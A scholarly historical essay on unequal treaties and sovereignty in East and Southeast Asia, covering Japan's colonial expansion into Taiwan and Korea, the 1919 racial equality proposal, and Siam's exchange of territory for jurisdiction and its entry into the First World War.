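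Oppenheim's 1905 textbook listed Japan as a full member of the family of nations and described the position of China, Siam and Korea as doubtful. That November, Japan took control of Korea's foreign relations. The powers began to close their legations in Seoul and would soon open embassies in Tokyo.

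## Japan as a colonial power in Taiwan and Korea

Japan began imposing unequal terms on its neighbours long before it was free of them itself. In 1876, while British consuls still tried British subjects in Yokohama, Japan obtained the right to try its own subjects in Korea. By 1910 it ruled both Taiwan and Korea.

### Taiwan as ungoverned land

In 1871 a storm stranded 66 Ryūkyū Islanders on Taiwan, where local people killed 54 of them. China claimed Taiwan, and the Ryūkyū kingdom paid tribute to both China and Japan. The Japanese government treated the dead as its own subjects. Its adviser Charles LeGendre, a former American consul in China, argued that under international law China owned the eastern part of the island only if it governed and civilized the people there. If it did not, a great power could take the land, provided that it brought civilization. Shogo Suzuki cites a memorandum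 in which LeGendre recommended announcing a punitive expedition as the "ostensible object", although the real one was annexation.

Japan sent troops to Taiwan in 1874. It meant to keep its colonial aims secret, yet it gave the office in charge the official English title "Colonization Office". Sir Harry Parkes, the British minister, thought the Japanese were making "a false step" to "gratify national conceit". Japan withdrew that year after China agreed to pay compensation, and annexed the Ryūkyū kingdom in 1879.

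Japan gained all of Taiwan and the Liaodong peninsula under the peace treaty of 1895, but later returned Liaodong. Kabayama Sukenori, an officer who had taken part in the 1874 expedition to Taiwan, became the island's first governor-general and put down local resistance. According to Suzuki, Japan's leaders saw having a colony as a hallmark of a civilized state.

### The treaty of 1876 with Korea

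On 20 September 1875 Korean batteries on Kanghwa Island, near Seoul, fired on a boat from the Japanese warship Unyō. Over the next two days the ship shelled the batteries, sailed to another island and landed men, who burned a fortress town. In a published report, the Japanese government said that the ship had been looking for drinking water, that it had been flying the Japanese flag and that all the fighting took place on one day. Kim (2023), in *Revisiting the Origin of Modern Korea-Japan Relations*, uses the captain's original report, which researchers found in 2002, to show that all three statements were false. The claim about drinking water served a legal purpose because, as the captain later pointed out, a ship that needed water could enter foreign territorial waters without breaking international law.

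Kim also argues that Itō Hirobumi and other leaders knew of the plan beforehand. His main evidence is a memorandum by the French adviser Boissonade on compensation for the incident. Kim dates the memorandum to nine days before the shooting. Earlier scholars had dated it to 31 September, a day that does not exist, so the argument depends partly on Kim's correction.

In February 1876 the Japanese envoy Kuroda Kiyotaka arrived at Kanghwa with warships, 400 soldiers and four Gatling guns. He was copying Matthew Perry, the American commodore who had forced Japan to open its ports two decades earlier. Much of the display was bluff, since the Japanese had 809 men but claimed to have 4,000, and Kuroda had secret orders to withdraw if the talks failed. The Korean negotiator, Sin Heon, asked for more time because opening ports was something his country had "never experienced", but he signed a treaty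 within weeks.

Article X of the *Treaty of Peace and Friendship*, as printed in "The World and Japan" Database, provided that Japanese authorities would try any Japanese resident of the open ports who committed an offence against a Korean. Koreans in Japan received no matching privilege. Sin Heon's government had asked for officials of both countries to investigate such cases together, but Japan refused. The Koreans did get the most-favoured-nation clause removed. They thought the clause was pointless because they could not imagine signing a treaty with anyone else.

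Article I of the 1876 Treaty of Ganghwa stated, "Chosen [Korea] being an independent state enjoys the same sovereign rights as does Japan." Korea had long paid tribute to China. The treaty's Chinese text used a term, *jaju* in Korean, for a country that managed its own affairs, which Koreans and Chinese thought a tributary state could do. Japan's foreign ministry translated it into English as "independent state". Japan therefore appeared to Western readers to be bringing Korea into the society of sovereign states, but it was also weakening the claim of China, the one power that might have protected Korea. Kim sees a pattern in which Japan left wording vague while it was weak and interpreted it to its own advantage once it was strong.

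Japan could not yet treat China in this way. Their treaty of 1871 gave each country limited jurisdiction over its own people in the other and contained no most-favoured-nation clause. In 1896, after defeating China, Japan replaced it with a Western-style treaty under which Japanese consuls kept their courts in China but Chinese consuls no longer had jurisdiction in Japan.

### Korea's search for recognition

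The Chinese official Li Hongzhang urged the Koreans to sign treaties with Western states to restrain Japan. He compared the policy to using one poison to neutralize another. In 1882 he helped arrange a treaty between Korea and the United States that was fairer to Korea than its treaty with Japan. It let Korea set its own customs rates. The United States promised to give up extraterritoriality once Korea had reformed its legal system, and to offer its good offices if another power treated Korea unjustly.

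Li wanted the treaty to describe Korea as a self-governing vassal of China. The American negotiator refused, so the Korean king sent the president a separate letter acknowledging the relationship. Later that year China obtained extraterritoriality in Korea for its subjects. The trade regulations, reproduced by the Office of the Historian, call Korea China's "tributary state" and bar other countries from claiming the new terms under most-favoured-nation clauses. Britain and Germany made treaties with Korea in 1883. Korea now had formal relations with several Western states, but they had no settled view of whether it was sovereign.

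Korean officials also studied Western international law. Ki-Won Hong (2026), in *Western International Law in 19th Century Chosŏn*, reports that Henry Wheaton's textbook reached Korea in 1880 in a Chinese translation. In 1896 the education ministry published a work by the Swiss jurist Johann Kaspar Bluntschli, which appealed to Korean officials because it extended sovereign equality, in principle, to small and non-European nations. China had already recognized Korea as fully independent after losing the war with Japan. In 1897 King Kojong took the title of emperor.

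### What the powers received for their consent

None of this protected Korea when Japan defeated Russia. In July 1905 the American secretary of war, William Taft, told the Japanese prime minister that he approved of Japanese control over Korea, and the prime minister said Japan had no designs on the Philippines, which the United States had taken in 1898. In August Britain renewed its alliance with Japan and accepted Japan's right to guide and control Korea, and Japan agreed to extend the alliance to the defence of India. When Japan imposed a protectorate on Korea that November, the United States did not offer the help it had promised in 1882.

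Kojong still hoped to appeal to the powers collectively. In October 1905 Russia, then still hostile to Japan, had invited Korea to a peace conference it was organizing at The Hague. Han uses Japanese diplomatic records in *Japan's Response to Korea's Dispatch of Special Envoy* to show how that invitation lost its value. A new Russian foreign minister, Alexander Izvolsky, wanted to concentrate on Europe and settle with Japan. In October 1906 Russia told Japan that it would not invite Korea, but it kept the country on its lists. Han thinks Russia was keeping the question open as a bargaining counter to get Japan to recognize Russia's special position in Outer Mongolia.

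Japan responded by hurrying to reach an agreement with France, Russia's ally. Japan wanted French support over Korea and access to French lenders, and France wanted security for its colony in Indochina. They signed the agreement on 10 June 1907, five days before the conference opened. On the eve of the opening, Russia stated that it had never invited Korea. In July, Russia and Japan reached a secret agreement in which Russia accepted Japan's freedom of action in Korea and Japan accepted Russia's interests in Outer Mongolia.

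### The envoys at The Hague

Three Korean envoys, Yi Sangsŏl, Yi Jun and Yi Wijong, reached The Hague around 25 June. They wrote to every delegation except those of Japan and its ally Britain, arguing that the protectorate treaty was invalid because Japan had obtained it by force. The conference would not admit them. Alexis Dudden, in a passage reprinted as Far Outliers' *How Korea Became Illegal in 1907* (2007), explains that the 1905 treaty had transferred Korea's foreign relations to Tokyo, so Koreans could not attend a conference of states to complain about it. The delegates would have had to assume the treaty was invalid before they could hear the envoys argue that it was.

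The Japanese government had known about the mission since May, partly from the French consul in Seoul, but did not stop it. Han suggests that Japan preferred to let the envoys arrive and be refused, because the refusal would show publicly that other states accepted the protectorate. The Koreans flew their flag from their hotel and put their case to the press. In a talk reported by London Korean Links (2007), the historian Koen De Ceuster called them "skilled spin doctors". Yi Jun died in The Hague that summer. A North Korean stamp issued for the centenary shows him killing himself in the conference hall, which the envoys never entered as delegates.

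Kojong disowned the mission and, according to a cable in the Gisborne Times' *Peace Conference* (1907), called the envoys' credentials forgeries, although he had reportedly paid their expenses. Itō, who now supervised Korea as Japan's resident-general, saw a chance to take over the country's taxation, courts and army. Most of the Japanese cabinet at first preferred to leave Kojong on the throne, but angry newspapers in Japan demanded his removal. The British, French and American ambassadors in Tokyo told the foreign ministry that whatever Japan decided was unavoidable. Itō made Kojong abdicate on 19 July, and five days later a new treaty gave Japan control of Korea's internal government.

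In 1909 a Korean nationalist, An Chunggŭn, assassinated Itō. Japan annexed Korea in August 1910 and declared Korea's treaties with other states at an end. The Western powers, which had never given Korea jurisdiction over foreigners there, gave it to Japan, and Japanese courts took over the consuls' cases. Japan softened the change for foreign merchants by promising to keep the existing customs duties for ten years.

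### Did Japan learn empire from Europe?

Shogo Suzuki argues in his thesis, and later in *Civilization and Empire*, that members of European international society respected one another's sovereignty, at least in principle, but also believed that they could use force to bring civilization to outsiders. Historians have often described the spread of this society as the spread of rules that made relations between states more orderly. Japan encountered both kinds of conduct at once, mainly through powers that had empires. Its leaders concluded that a civilized state signed treaties, kept the laws of war and civilized others. Japan behaved this way for a European audience, and Suzuki calls its Asian neighbours "props on the stage".

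Japanese writings of the period support him. In 1885 Fukuzawa Yukichi, exasperated by the slow pace of reform in Korea, urged Japan to treat China and Korea as Western nations treated them. A year earlier Hanabusa Yoshimoto, a former minister to Korea, had asked the foreign minister whether "the most civilised Asians" should join Europeans in developing barbarous lands.

The main reply is that Japan had more immediate reasons to expand. The historian Marlene Mayo explains the Taiwan expedition as a way to relieve unrest at home. A quarrel over invading Korea had split the government in 1873. In early 1874 attackers tried to kill the senior minister Iwakura Tomomi, and former samurai rebelled in the south-west. Suzuki answers that officials were planning to colonize Taiwan as early as 1872, before these crises. But discontented samurai mattered in 1875 too. Kim shows that the government used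 the fighting at Kanghwa to postpone a dispute over cabinet reform, and two of the government's leading opponents resigned. The government also wanted to satisfy people who were calling for an invasion it could not afford.

Security also motivated Japan's expansion. Japan's leaders had put off action against Korea in 1873 partly because they feared Russia, and they acted soon after a treaty settled Japan's northern border with Russia in August 1875. Japan later fought China and Russia to keep either from controlling the peninsula. Japan also did not need Europeans to teach it how to dominate weaker neighbours. Shahabuddin points out that the lord of Satsuma, in southern Japan, conquered the Ryūkyū kingdom in 1609. Satsuma's inspectors supervised the Ryūkyūan king, but Japan left the kingdom officially independent to avoid a confrontation with China.

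These explanations can be combined. Domestic politics can explain why the government wanted a success in 1876, but not why it sought that success through a treaty with consular courts. Kim himself thinks that by imitating Perry, Japan's leaders let their public feel like civilizers instead of victims. Suzuki's argument is strongest for these early years, when Japan still had to prove itself, and he accepts that Japanese imperialism had many causes. His argument explains less about the protectorate of 1905. By then Japan had closed the foreign courts in its own territory and won an alliance with Britain, and its leaders had just fought a costly war over Korea.

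### The racial equality proposal of 1919

Japan attended the Paris Peace Conference in 1919 as one of the five great powers. Its delegates had instructions to seek some protection against racial prejudice if the conference created a League of Nations. According to Hatcho's *The League of Nations and the principle of racial equality*, the delegates first sounded out Robert Lansing and Edward House, two senior Americans who were sympathetic. An early Japanese draft dealt with how each state treated foreigners in its territory.

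That wording would have helped Japanese emigrants in California but not Koreans or Taiwanese at home, because they were the emperor's subjects, not foreigners. Shimazu (1995), in *The Racial Equality Proposal at the 1919 Paris Peace Conference*, concludes that Japan did not originally intend to demand equality for all races. It wanted to secure its rank among the Western great powers, ease its disputes over immigration and help a prime minister who had to persuade sceptics at home to accept the League. In March, while the delegates were lobbying in Paris, Japanese forces were suppressing mass demonstrations for independence in Korea.

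The commission drafting the League's covenant rejected Japan's first proposal on 13 February. On 11 April Japan proposed a milder version, which would have added the principle of the equality of nations to the preamble. Eleven of the seventeen members present supported it. The *Documentary History* names France, Italy and China among them, although China was then disputing Japan's claim to former German rights in its province of Shandong. The American president, Woodrow Wilson, who was chairing, ruled that the amendment had failed because the vote was not unanimous. French newspapers complained indignantly, according to the Ashburton Guardian's *Peace Conference* (1919), that Wilson had just accepted a majority vote to make Geneva the League's seat.

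The British Empire delegation opposed the amendment most firmly, above all William Hughes, the Australian prime minister, whose country restricted non-white immigration. Shimazu thinks Wilson imposed the ruling because he wanted the League above almost all else. Wilson himself argued that the covenant already recognized the equality of states and that the amendment would stir up controversy outside the commission. The minutes also record the objection that Japan's permanent seat on the League's Executive Council would make it fully equal to the other great powers.

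This was true of Japan's rank, but the proposal also concerned the treatment of Japanese people. Baron Makino, one of the delegates, linked the two at the full session of the conference on 28 April. Papers Past's *A Rejection of Racial Equality* prints a version of his speech in which he warned that denying equal treatment to some nationals would reflect on their "quality and status". He expressed "poignant regret" but did not ask for another vote. Japan joined the League and took its permanent seat, and Australia kept its immigration policy.

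## Siam, 1855–1909: royal diplomacy and the exchange of territory for jurisdiction

Siam could not have stopped Britain or France by force, and it won no war against a European power. It stayed independent while Britain took Burma to its west and France took Vietnam, Cambodia and Laos to its east. By 1909 it had also recovered much of its jurisdiction over foreigners, mostly in exchange for land.

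### The Bowring Treaty

Before 1855 Siam expected foreigners to obey its laws, and its 1833 treaty with the United States required American merchants to do so. In 1850 Siamese ministers told a British envoy that they could not see "a single advantage" in having a British consul. King Mongkut, who came to the throne in 1851, took a different view. He had spent 27 years as a Buddhist monk, learned English from American missionaries and read the Singapore newspapers. He understood that China had made concessions to Britain in 1842 because it had lost a war, while most Siamese believed it had merely wanted to avoid further annoyance.

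Sir John Bowring, Britain's chief representative in China, arrived in Siam in April 1855 and signed a treaty about two weeks later. It let a British consul try British subjects accused of crimes and sit with Siamese officials to hear disputes between British and Siamese subjects. It also limited import duties to 3 per cent. Suthiwartnarueput's *From Extraterritoriality to Equality* shows that the Siamese negotiators argued at length about whether a consul should come at all, but said almost nothing about his power to judge. They also accepted a clause that let either side ask for a revision after ten years but not end the treaty, so Siam needed Britain's consent for every later change.

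Historians disagree about how freely Mongkut signed. LSE's *The Bowring Treaty of 1855* (2023) argues from British and Siamese records that Bowring, unlike Perry in Japan, did not use gunboats to intimidate the court, and that London never told him to. But Numnonda's *The Anglo-Siamese Negotiations, 1900-1909* quotes Bowring's warning that, if he failed, he would return after consulting his French and American colleagues "and the British Admiral". Bowring had also mentioned the many British warships in the China Sea. He did not need to threaten Bangkok directly, because Mongkut already knew what had happened to China and Burma.

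Mongkut defended his policy with a story about two travellers carrying jute. One traded his jute for cotton and later the cotton for silk, while the other kept his jute and arrived with a heavy, worthless load.

### How the protégés multiplied

In 1855 only a handful of Britons lived in Bangkok, and a treaty exempting them from Siamese courts seemed a minor concession. The exemption became more significant when Britain and France annexed Siam's neighbours, because Burmese, Shans, Lao, Cambodians and Vietnamese living in Siam could then claim it too. Foreign consulates also registered Chinese residents as protégés, although China had no treaty with Siam. By 1909 the treaty powers had 22,935 Asian subjects and protégés in the country, including 16,215 under France and 5,390 under Britain.

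French registration caused the most trouble. Siamese armies had taken captives from Laos, Cambodia and Vietnam, and France claimed their descendants, however remote, for its protection. Prince Devawongse, the foreign minister, remarked that France might claim him too, since he had Cambodian ancestors. The Siamese legation in Paris complained that people openly bought and sold blank letters of protection, and that criminals obtained them before committing crimes.

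In 1904 the police arrested a man named Ploy for injuring a neighbour. Ploy first said that he was in the navy, but then produced a certificate that identified him as a French Cambodian subject. The Siamese found that he and his father were Siamese and had served in the navy for more than ten years, and Ploy had a sailor's tattoo on his wrist. The French consul insisted, and Siam handed Ploy over.

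Britain was more willing to limit the number of people under its protection. In 1899 it agreed to protect the children of its Asian subjects in Siam but not their grandchildren, and to investigate doubtful cases jointly with the Siamese.

### The gunboats of 1893 and the declaration of 1896

France also wanted land, and claimed the Lao territories east of the Mekong on the grounds that they had sometimes acknowledged the ruler of Annam, in central Vietnam, which France now controlled. Minor rulers in the region had often paid tribute to more than one king, so Siam could make a similar claim to much of the same land.

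On 13 July 1893 two French gunboats forced their way up the river to Bangkok. A week later France demanded everything east of the Mekong and an indemnity. Siam accepted all but one of the terms, and France blockaded the capital. The Siamese had consulted British diplomats at almost every step and expected help, because Britain had the largest trade in the country. Britain gave friendly advice but declined to intervene, and on 29 July Siam accepted everything. France then added new demands. It occupied the port of Chantabun as a guarantee and barred Siamese troops from a 25-kilometre-wide strip along Siam's bank of the Mekong.

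On 15 January 1896 Britain and France signed a declaration about Siam without consulting it. In the text printed by the Office of the Historian, each promised not to "advance their armed forces" without the other's consent into the basin of the Menam, the river that runs through Bangkok, or three neighbouring river basins. According to Hansard, a British minister assured Parliament that the declaration was as binding as a convention.

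The declaration protected the centre of the kingdom but left out the Malay peninsula, the north-east and the western provinces of Cambodia, which Siam then held. In a secret convention of 1897, Siam promised Britain not to cede land in the peninsula to any third power, and Britain promised to help Siam resist any that tried to gain control there. In April 1904 Britain and France went further than their earlier declaration by recognizing British influence west of the Menam basin and French influence to the east, as FCDO's *Declaration between the United Kingdom and France concerning Siam* (1905) shows.

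### Reform and Bangkok's control of the provinces

Mongkut's son Chulalongkorn, who reigned from 1868 to 1910, believed that foreigners kept their own courts in Siam mainly because Siamese law differed so much from theirs. The old penalties included pouring molten silver down the throat of anyone who stole from the treasury. An ordinary case in Bangkok passed back and forth between a court that gathered the evidence, a council of twelve judges that decided who should win, and two officials who fixed the punishment or damages.

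In 1892 the king replaced the old offices of state with ministries that each handled one field, including a Ministry of Justice. The government opened a law school, sent students abroad and hired European legal advisers. In 1903–04 the Bangkok courts had 12,322 cases and left only 177 unfinished. The government completed the abolition of slavery in 1905. A penal code, in preparation since 1897, came into force in September 1908, along with a new law on the courts and a code of civil procedure. Because the treaties capped import duties, the government relied for some time on revenue from gambling concessions and its opium monopoly.

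These reforms also extended Bangkok's power over places it had ruled only loosely. The northern principality of Chiang Mai paid tribute to Bangkok but had its own prince. British subjects from Burma traded in teak there, and the journey to the consular court in Bangkok could take months. Under a treaty of 1883, judges appointed by the king of Siam tried cases involving British subjects in Chiang Mai. A British consul could attend and, if the defendant was British, move the case to his own court. Consuls did so only three times between 1884 and 1902. In the 1880s neither Japan nor China had a comparable share of jurisdiction over Westerners. By 1896 the arrangement covered most of northern Siam.

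Suthiwartnarueput presents the Chiang Mai court as Siam's first step in recovering its sovereignty. Tanodomdej (2024), reviewing *From Extraterritoriality to Equality*, points out that Bangkok had previously needed the prince's consent to exercise jurisdiction there, and that a reader could conclude that Siam colluded with the British Empire. Both accounts can be right, since the treaty took power from both the British consul and the prince.

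Bangkok's control was still uneven. Two north-eastern provinces, Udon and Isan, were so far behind in 1907 that France insisted on special courts there. Numnonda describes Siam's hold on the Malay states of Kedah, Kelantan, Trengganu and Perlis as "shadowy and feeble", though their sultans, who disliked it, were too weak to end it. Even so, the British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, accepted that the secret convention of 1897 would acknowledge Siam's rights over Kelantan and Trengganu, whether or not history supported them. Siam later benefited from these rights because it could trade them away.

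### Land for jurisdiction

Siam first bargained with France, offering Melouprey and Bassac, about 12,000 square miles, in a convention of 1902. In return, France agreed to leave Chantabun and revise its lists of protégés. French colonial enthusiasts attacked the convention so fiercely that the government never put it to a vote.

Siam conceded more in the replacement, signed on 13 February 1904. It gave up Melouprey, Bassac, the part of Luang Prabang west of the Mekong and some smaller areas, including the port of Kratt. It also lost the right to object to doubtful names already on the French lists. In return, France accepted a court like the one in Chiang Mai for four northern provinces. It also agreed not to protect the grandchildren of its Asian subjects, or people who had settled in Siam before France took control of their homelands.

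On 23 March 1907 Siam ceded Battambang, Siem Reap and Sisophon, including the ruins of Angkor, to France, which returned Kratt and the district of Dan Sai. France also gave up consular jurisdiction over its Asian subjects and protégés throughout Siam, but kept it over French citizens and other non-Asian subjects.

On 10 March 1909 Siam transferred Kedah, Kelantan, Trengganu and Perlis to Britain. In return, Britain made a broader concession on jurisdiction, covering British subjects of every race. They also cancelled the secret convention of 1897, and Siam received a loan of £4 million for a railway down the peninsula. Siam had to promise not to cede or lease any territory in the peninsula to another foreign government, and this time Britain promised no protection in exchange.

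Both treaties relied on "International Courts", which were Siamese courts, often the ordinary provincial ones, with extra safeguards for foreigners. Which court heard a case depended on the foreigner's race and date of registration.

| Who | Registered before the treaty | Registered afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| French Asian subjects and protégés | International Court | Ordinary Siamese court, except in Udon and Isan |
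| British Asian subjects | International Court, with a European adviser present if they were defendants | Ordinary Siamese court, with the same adviser |
| British subjects not of Asian descent | International Court, with a European adviser as one of the judges | Ordinary Siamese court, with the same adviser as a judge |
| French citizens and other non-Asian French subjects | French consular court, except perhaps in four northern provinces | The same |

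When the defendant was a Briton not of Asian descent, the European adviser's opinion prevailed over that of the Siamese judges. In the International Courts, the consul could still take over a case against one of his country's subjects until Siam issued a code covering the matter. The French consul therefore lost this power over most criminal charges when the penal code came into force in 1908. The International Courts would close once Siam had completed all its codes. Two European judges had to sign judgments on appeals from these courts and, in most British cases, from the ordinary courts.

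Siam also gave the people covered by the two treaties the right to own land, live and travel anywhere in the country. It had withheld these rights for decades to have something to bargain with, as Japan had done with access to its interior.

It is doubtful whether Siam made a fair exchange. Its American general adviser considered the Malay states a constant source of trouble, and many Siamese expected France to take Battambang and Siem Reap eventually. But newspapers in Bangkok complained in 1909 that Siam could soon have won the same concessions by improving its courts, without ceding land. Denmark's treaty of 1913 gives this argument some support, because it closely followed the British one and Siam ceded no land for it. However, Denmark had far fewer subjects in Siam and no neighbouring colony.

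The reforms did affect the negotiations. Ralph Paget, the British minister in Bangkok, listed the new legal codes and better courts among his reasons for wanting a treaty, along with the growing number of British subjects and their wish to own land. Some members of the British cabinet did not want the Malay states. Colonial officials found the bargain attractive because of the territory, and the new codes made it easier to defend placing British subjects under Siamese judges.

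### Kings among kings

Englehart (2010), in *Representing civilization*, argues that Siam won recognition largely through the conduct of its royal family. European aristocrats ranked people by class as well as race, so a foreign king could sometimes use his rank to offset his race. In 1881, for example, the German crown prince objected when King Kalākaua of Hawai'i took precedence over him at a London dinner. The Prince of Wales replied, in crudely racist language, that Kalākaua was either a king or had no business being there, and Kalākaua kept his place.

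Siamese diplomats had already noticed that rank mattered. When an embassy visited London in 1857, journalists treated it as a theatrical curiosity until they learned that its leader was related to the king and spoke English. Siam put princes in charge of later missions and sent others to English schools. In 1880 it won a permanent legation in London, mainly because the British consul-general in Bangkok hoped this would get him promoted. Siam could then deal directly with the Foreign Office instead of the government of India, which controlled Britain's relations with most Asian rulers.

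Englehart compares Siam with Burma, where King Mindon also hired foreign advisers and tried to modernize his government. In 1872 Mindon sent Britain an embassy led by a commoner who spoke no English. The envoys met many chambers of commerce but few aristocrats. Britain annexed what remained of Burma in 1886.

Chulalongkorn toured Europe in 1897. The tsar received him "like a brother", wrote letters introducing him to other monarchs and pressed the French government to meet him. In England the king visited Harrow, where the crown prince was a pupil, and *The Times* praised his English and his knowledge of botany. But Chulalongkorn was disappointed that Queen Victoria gave him only a brief audience.

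The tour clearly improved Siam's image, but its effect on policy is harder to find. Suthiwartnarueput reports one probable result. In London Chulalongkorn told Salisbury that he wanted an agreement on registering British subjects to use as a precedent with France, and he got one in 1899. But France, which had registered about 6,000 people between 1893 and 1897, added about 8,000 more in the following fourteen months, despite the king's warm reception in Paris. The comparison with Burma is not conclusive either. Burma had already lost two wars and much of its territory to Britain, so it differed from Siam in more than its envoys' rank and dress.

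### Was Siam a buffer?

According to Country Studies, Siam survived because it was a useful and fairly stable buffer between the British and French empires. Englehart objects that British Burma and French Laos already shared a border by 1896. Britain and France had discussed creating a buffer state there, on the upper Mekong, but failed to agree. In August 1895 the Evening Post relayed a French report that the French ambassador had told Salisbury France did not accept the principle. When the two powers published their declaration the following January, The Spectator wrote that there would be "no buffer-State". The declaration also left both powers free to take Siam's outlying territory, and they did.

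These are good reasons not to call the declaration a guarantee of Siam, but they do not refute the explanation. A border in remote hills mattered less than control of Bangkok and the rice-growing plain around it. Englehart himself accepts that the declaration gave each power a veto over the other's advance, and such a veto could protect this central area whether or not anyone called it a buffer. The powers agreed to the declaration a year before Chulalongkorn's tour, so the tour cannot explain it.

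The rivalry between Britain and France explains much less about the courts. The two powers could have kept each other's armies out of Bangkok while their consuls kept trying cases there indefinitely. They gave up part of that jurisdiction after Siam had reformed its courts and offered them land. Numnonda thinks the rivalry helped keep Siam independent but doubts that it would have been enough without a king who knew how to use it. The events of 1893 support this doubt, because Siam faced the French gunboats alone even though Britain and France were already rivals.

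## Siam's entry into the First World War, 1917–1920

By 1914 Siam had given up land to regain part of its jurisdiction over foreigners, but Americans, Germans, Japanese and most French citizens were still judged by their own consuls, and the treaties still capped import duties. The First World War gave the Siamese government something other than land to offer in return for ending these restrictions.

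### Three years of neutrality

Siam declared itself neutral on 6 August 1914. According to the historian Stefan Hell in 1914-1918-online's *Siam* (2015), the decision caused no argument in Bangkok, because Siam had no stake in the war and nobody could tell who would win. The government also had reasons to stay on good terms with Germany. Before the war, German ships carried most of the traffic between Bangkok and the ports of Singapore and Hong Kong. German engineers worked on the railways, and German and American advisers helped balance British and French influence. Several influential princes had studied in Germany.

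Siam was meanwhile trying to get a better treaty from the United States, which was also neutral. Oblas, in *A Very Small Part of World Affairs*, follows these talks from 1909, when the State Department offered to end consular jurisdiction once Siam had completed its legal codes. It also offered to let Siam set its own tariff if American goods received most-favoured-nation treatment. Prince Devawongse, still foreign minister, turned the offer down. Britain had just placed its subjects under Siamese judges without waiting for the codes, and he feared that a treaty on weaker terms would give Britain and France an excuse to make no further concessions.

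Siam's American adviser, Jens Westengard, kept pressing for a new treaty with the United States. In 1914 a State Department official told him that serious talks would have to wait for a settlement with Turkey, which had just cancelled its capitulations. Westengard asked whether the United States would refuse a law-abiding country because another had broken the law. By February 1916 the department had drafted a treaty that gave Siam control of jurisdiction and customs, subject to most-favoured-nation treatment. Siam was still neutral, and only an article on religious toleration remained to be settled, when the United States entered the war in April 1917 and the talks stopped.

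### The cabinet meeting of May 1917

After Germany resumed unrestricted submarine warfare early in 1917, Washington urged other neutrals to break off relations with it. According to the historian David Stevenson's account, reprinted in Far Outliers' *Siam Enters World War I* (2021), Devawongse at first replied that Siam was very remote from the war and would wait to see what happened.

The Allies disagreed about whether Siam should join the war. In April, Arnold, the American chargé in Bangkok, reported that the French, Russian and Italian ministers had orders to press for a break with Germany, but that the British minister was against it (*The Chargé in Siam (Arnold) to the Secretary of State*). According to Stevenson, the British saw little to gain, since Siam was already helping them by deporting Indian opponents of British rule. The British minister also feared that the Siamese would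 ask for changes to the unequal treaties in return.

King Vajiravudh, who had succeeded Chulalongkorn in 1910, decided at a cabinet meeting on 28 May that Siam should join the Allies. Devawongse told the meeting that his envoys in France and Russia recommended breaking with Germany, while his envoy in London thought it unnecessary. American entry had made a German victory less likely, and the king thought that if Siam waited, Britain would end the war better able to resist Siam's requests. He hoped that the powers would revise or even cancel the unequal treaties, but he forbade his ministers to say so.

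Devawongse was uneasy but drafted a note that blamed Germany's illegal methods of warfare. When the minister of communications worried about running the railways without German experts, the king replaced him.

Vajiravudh had other motives. He had attended Sandhurst and Oxford and trained with a British regiment. In 1912 the authorities had uncovered a plot against him among junior army officers, and Hell thinks that a war against a major European power gave him a cause to rally the country around.

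Oblas doubts that Siam entered the war to abolish the old treaties. When the fighting ended, Devawongse was working only on a French treaty modelled on the British one of 1909, and the legation in London had done nothing to prepare for a larger request. In a note to Oblas's article, Prince Wan, who was in the Siamese delegation in Paris in 1919, adds that the king alone made the decision and was thinking of Siam's general position in the world. The cabinet discussion suggests that the king did have the treaties in mind, although Devawongse may have expected little. The king's ban on mentioning them may also help explain why his diplomats were poorly prepared in 1919.

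### Ships, internees and soldiers

Siam declared war on Germany and Austria-Hungary at about six in the morning on 22 July 1917. The government closed every German business and seized nine German steamers that had sheltered near Bangkok since the start of the war, before their crews could seriously damage them. It held 193 German and Austro-Hungarian men under guard at a military hospital, and 124 women and children, including the Siamese wives of Germans, at the German Club. In February 1918, under strong British pressure, it sent the prisoners to camps in India.

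The Allies were short of shipping and badly wanted the steamers. Siam rented them the seven largest and kept two. *Siam's Case for Revision of Obsolete Treaty Obligations*, a brief by the American lawyer Wolcott Pitkin, a former adviser to the Siamese government, gives the rent as fifteen shillings per ton per month. Pitkin writes that, at wartime rates, this was "almost like making a present of them". He exaggerates in claiming that Siam handed over all the ships. An American company had tried to buy all nine within ten days of the declaration of war. According to a telegram from Polk (1917), in *The Acting Secretary of State to the Chargé in Siam (Arnold)*, the company made its offer through a man named Pitkin, presumably the same lawyer.

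Siam could have stopped there, as some other small states did, but French diplomats suggested that it send drivers and airmen, and the king agreed. Pro-German members of the elite objected, and some religious groups argued that Buddhists should not take part in war. The minister of war called for volunteers in September 1917. The force had an aviation corps of 414 men and a motor corps of 870, including medical staff. Nearly 1,230 of them sailed on 20 June 1918 and reached Marseilles on 30 July.

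French officials there briefly mistook them for colonial troops from Indochina. Prince Charoon, the Siamese minister in Paris, had tried to prevent this confusion. Ruth (2018), reviewing Hell's book *Siam and World War I*, quotes Charoon's demand that the interpreters hold officers' rank, because the French belief that "we are the same as Annamites must be dissipated". Siam also refused to let its men travel on ships carrying Vietnamese and Chinese labourers. Ruth observes that the Siamese came to sound like the French in trying to persuade them. Japan had made a similar claim to respect in 1894 by contrasting itself with China.

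The airmen were still training when the war ended. The motor corps began carrying supplies behind the front in Champagne in October 1918, but French liaison officers who were supposed to advise the Siamese commanders gave orders directly to the Siamese soldiers. Charoon wrote to the king that the men "simply hate the French now", and the government considered withdrawing the force. After the armistice the French foreign ministry arranged for the motor corps to join the occupation of Germany, mainly to placate the Siamese. The corps stayed in the Palatinate until July 1919, and Siamese troops then marched in the victory parades in Paris, London and Brussels.

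Nineteen members of the force died, about half of them from influenza and the rest in accidents. Stevenson writes that the nineteen were killed, but according to Hell's more detailed account, none died in battle. Charoon called the expedition a "bit of show". Its purpose was to put Siamese soldiers, under their own flag, among the victors.

### What Siam asked for in Paris

In late 1918 Gaston Kahn, the French minister in Bangkok, offered to put French citizens under Siamese courts on roughly the terms that Britain had accepted in 1909. Eldon James, who now advised Siam on foreign affairs, thought that jurisdiction over 225 Frenchmen was worth little by itself. He wanted the powers to recognize Siam as a fully autonomous state, with control of its own tariff. France was also asking for the right to own property throughout the country, and James warned that if Siam granted this in return for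 jurisdiction alone, it would have nothing left to trade for the tariff.

Charoon, who led the delegation to the peace conference, wanted to go further and end all foreign interference in Siamese courts. On 22 February 1919 his delegation sent the British a memorandum and a draft treaty, and it also gave the draft to the French and Americans. In the memorandum, the delegates argued that Siam had accepted consular courts in the 1850s because the two civilizations were so different and few foreigners lived in Siam, and that neither reason still applied. They added that compulsory European advisers made little sense when Siam had judges educated in the West. They also noted that Siam had joined the war before its outcome was clear and had lost some trade by doing so. They concluded that a state that had acted independently in wartime should have the full rights of an independent state.

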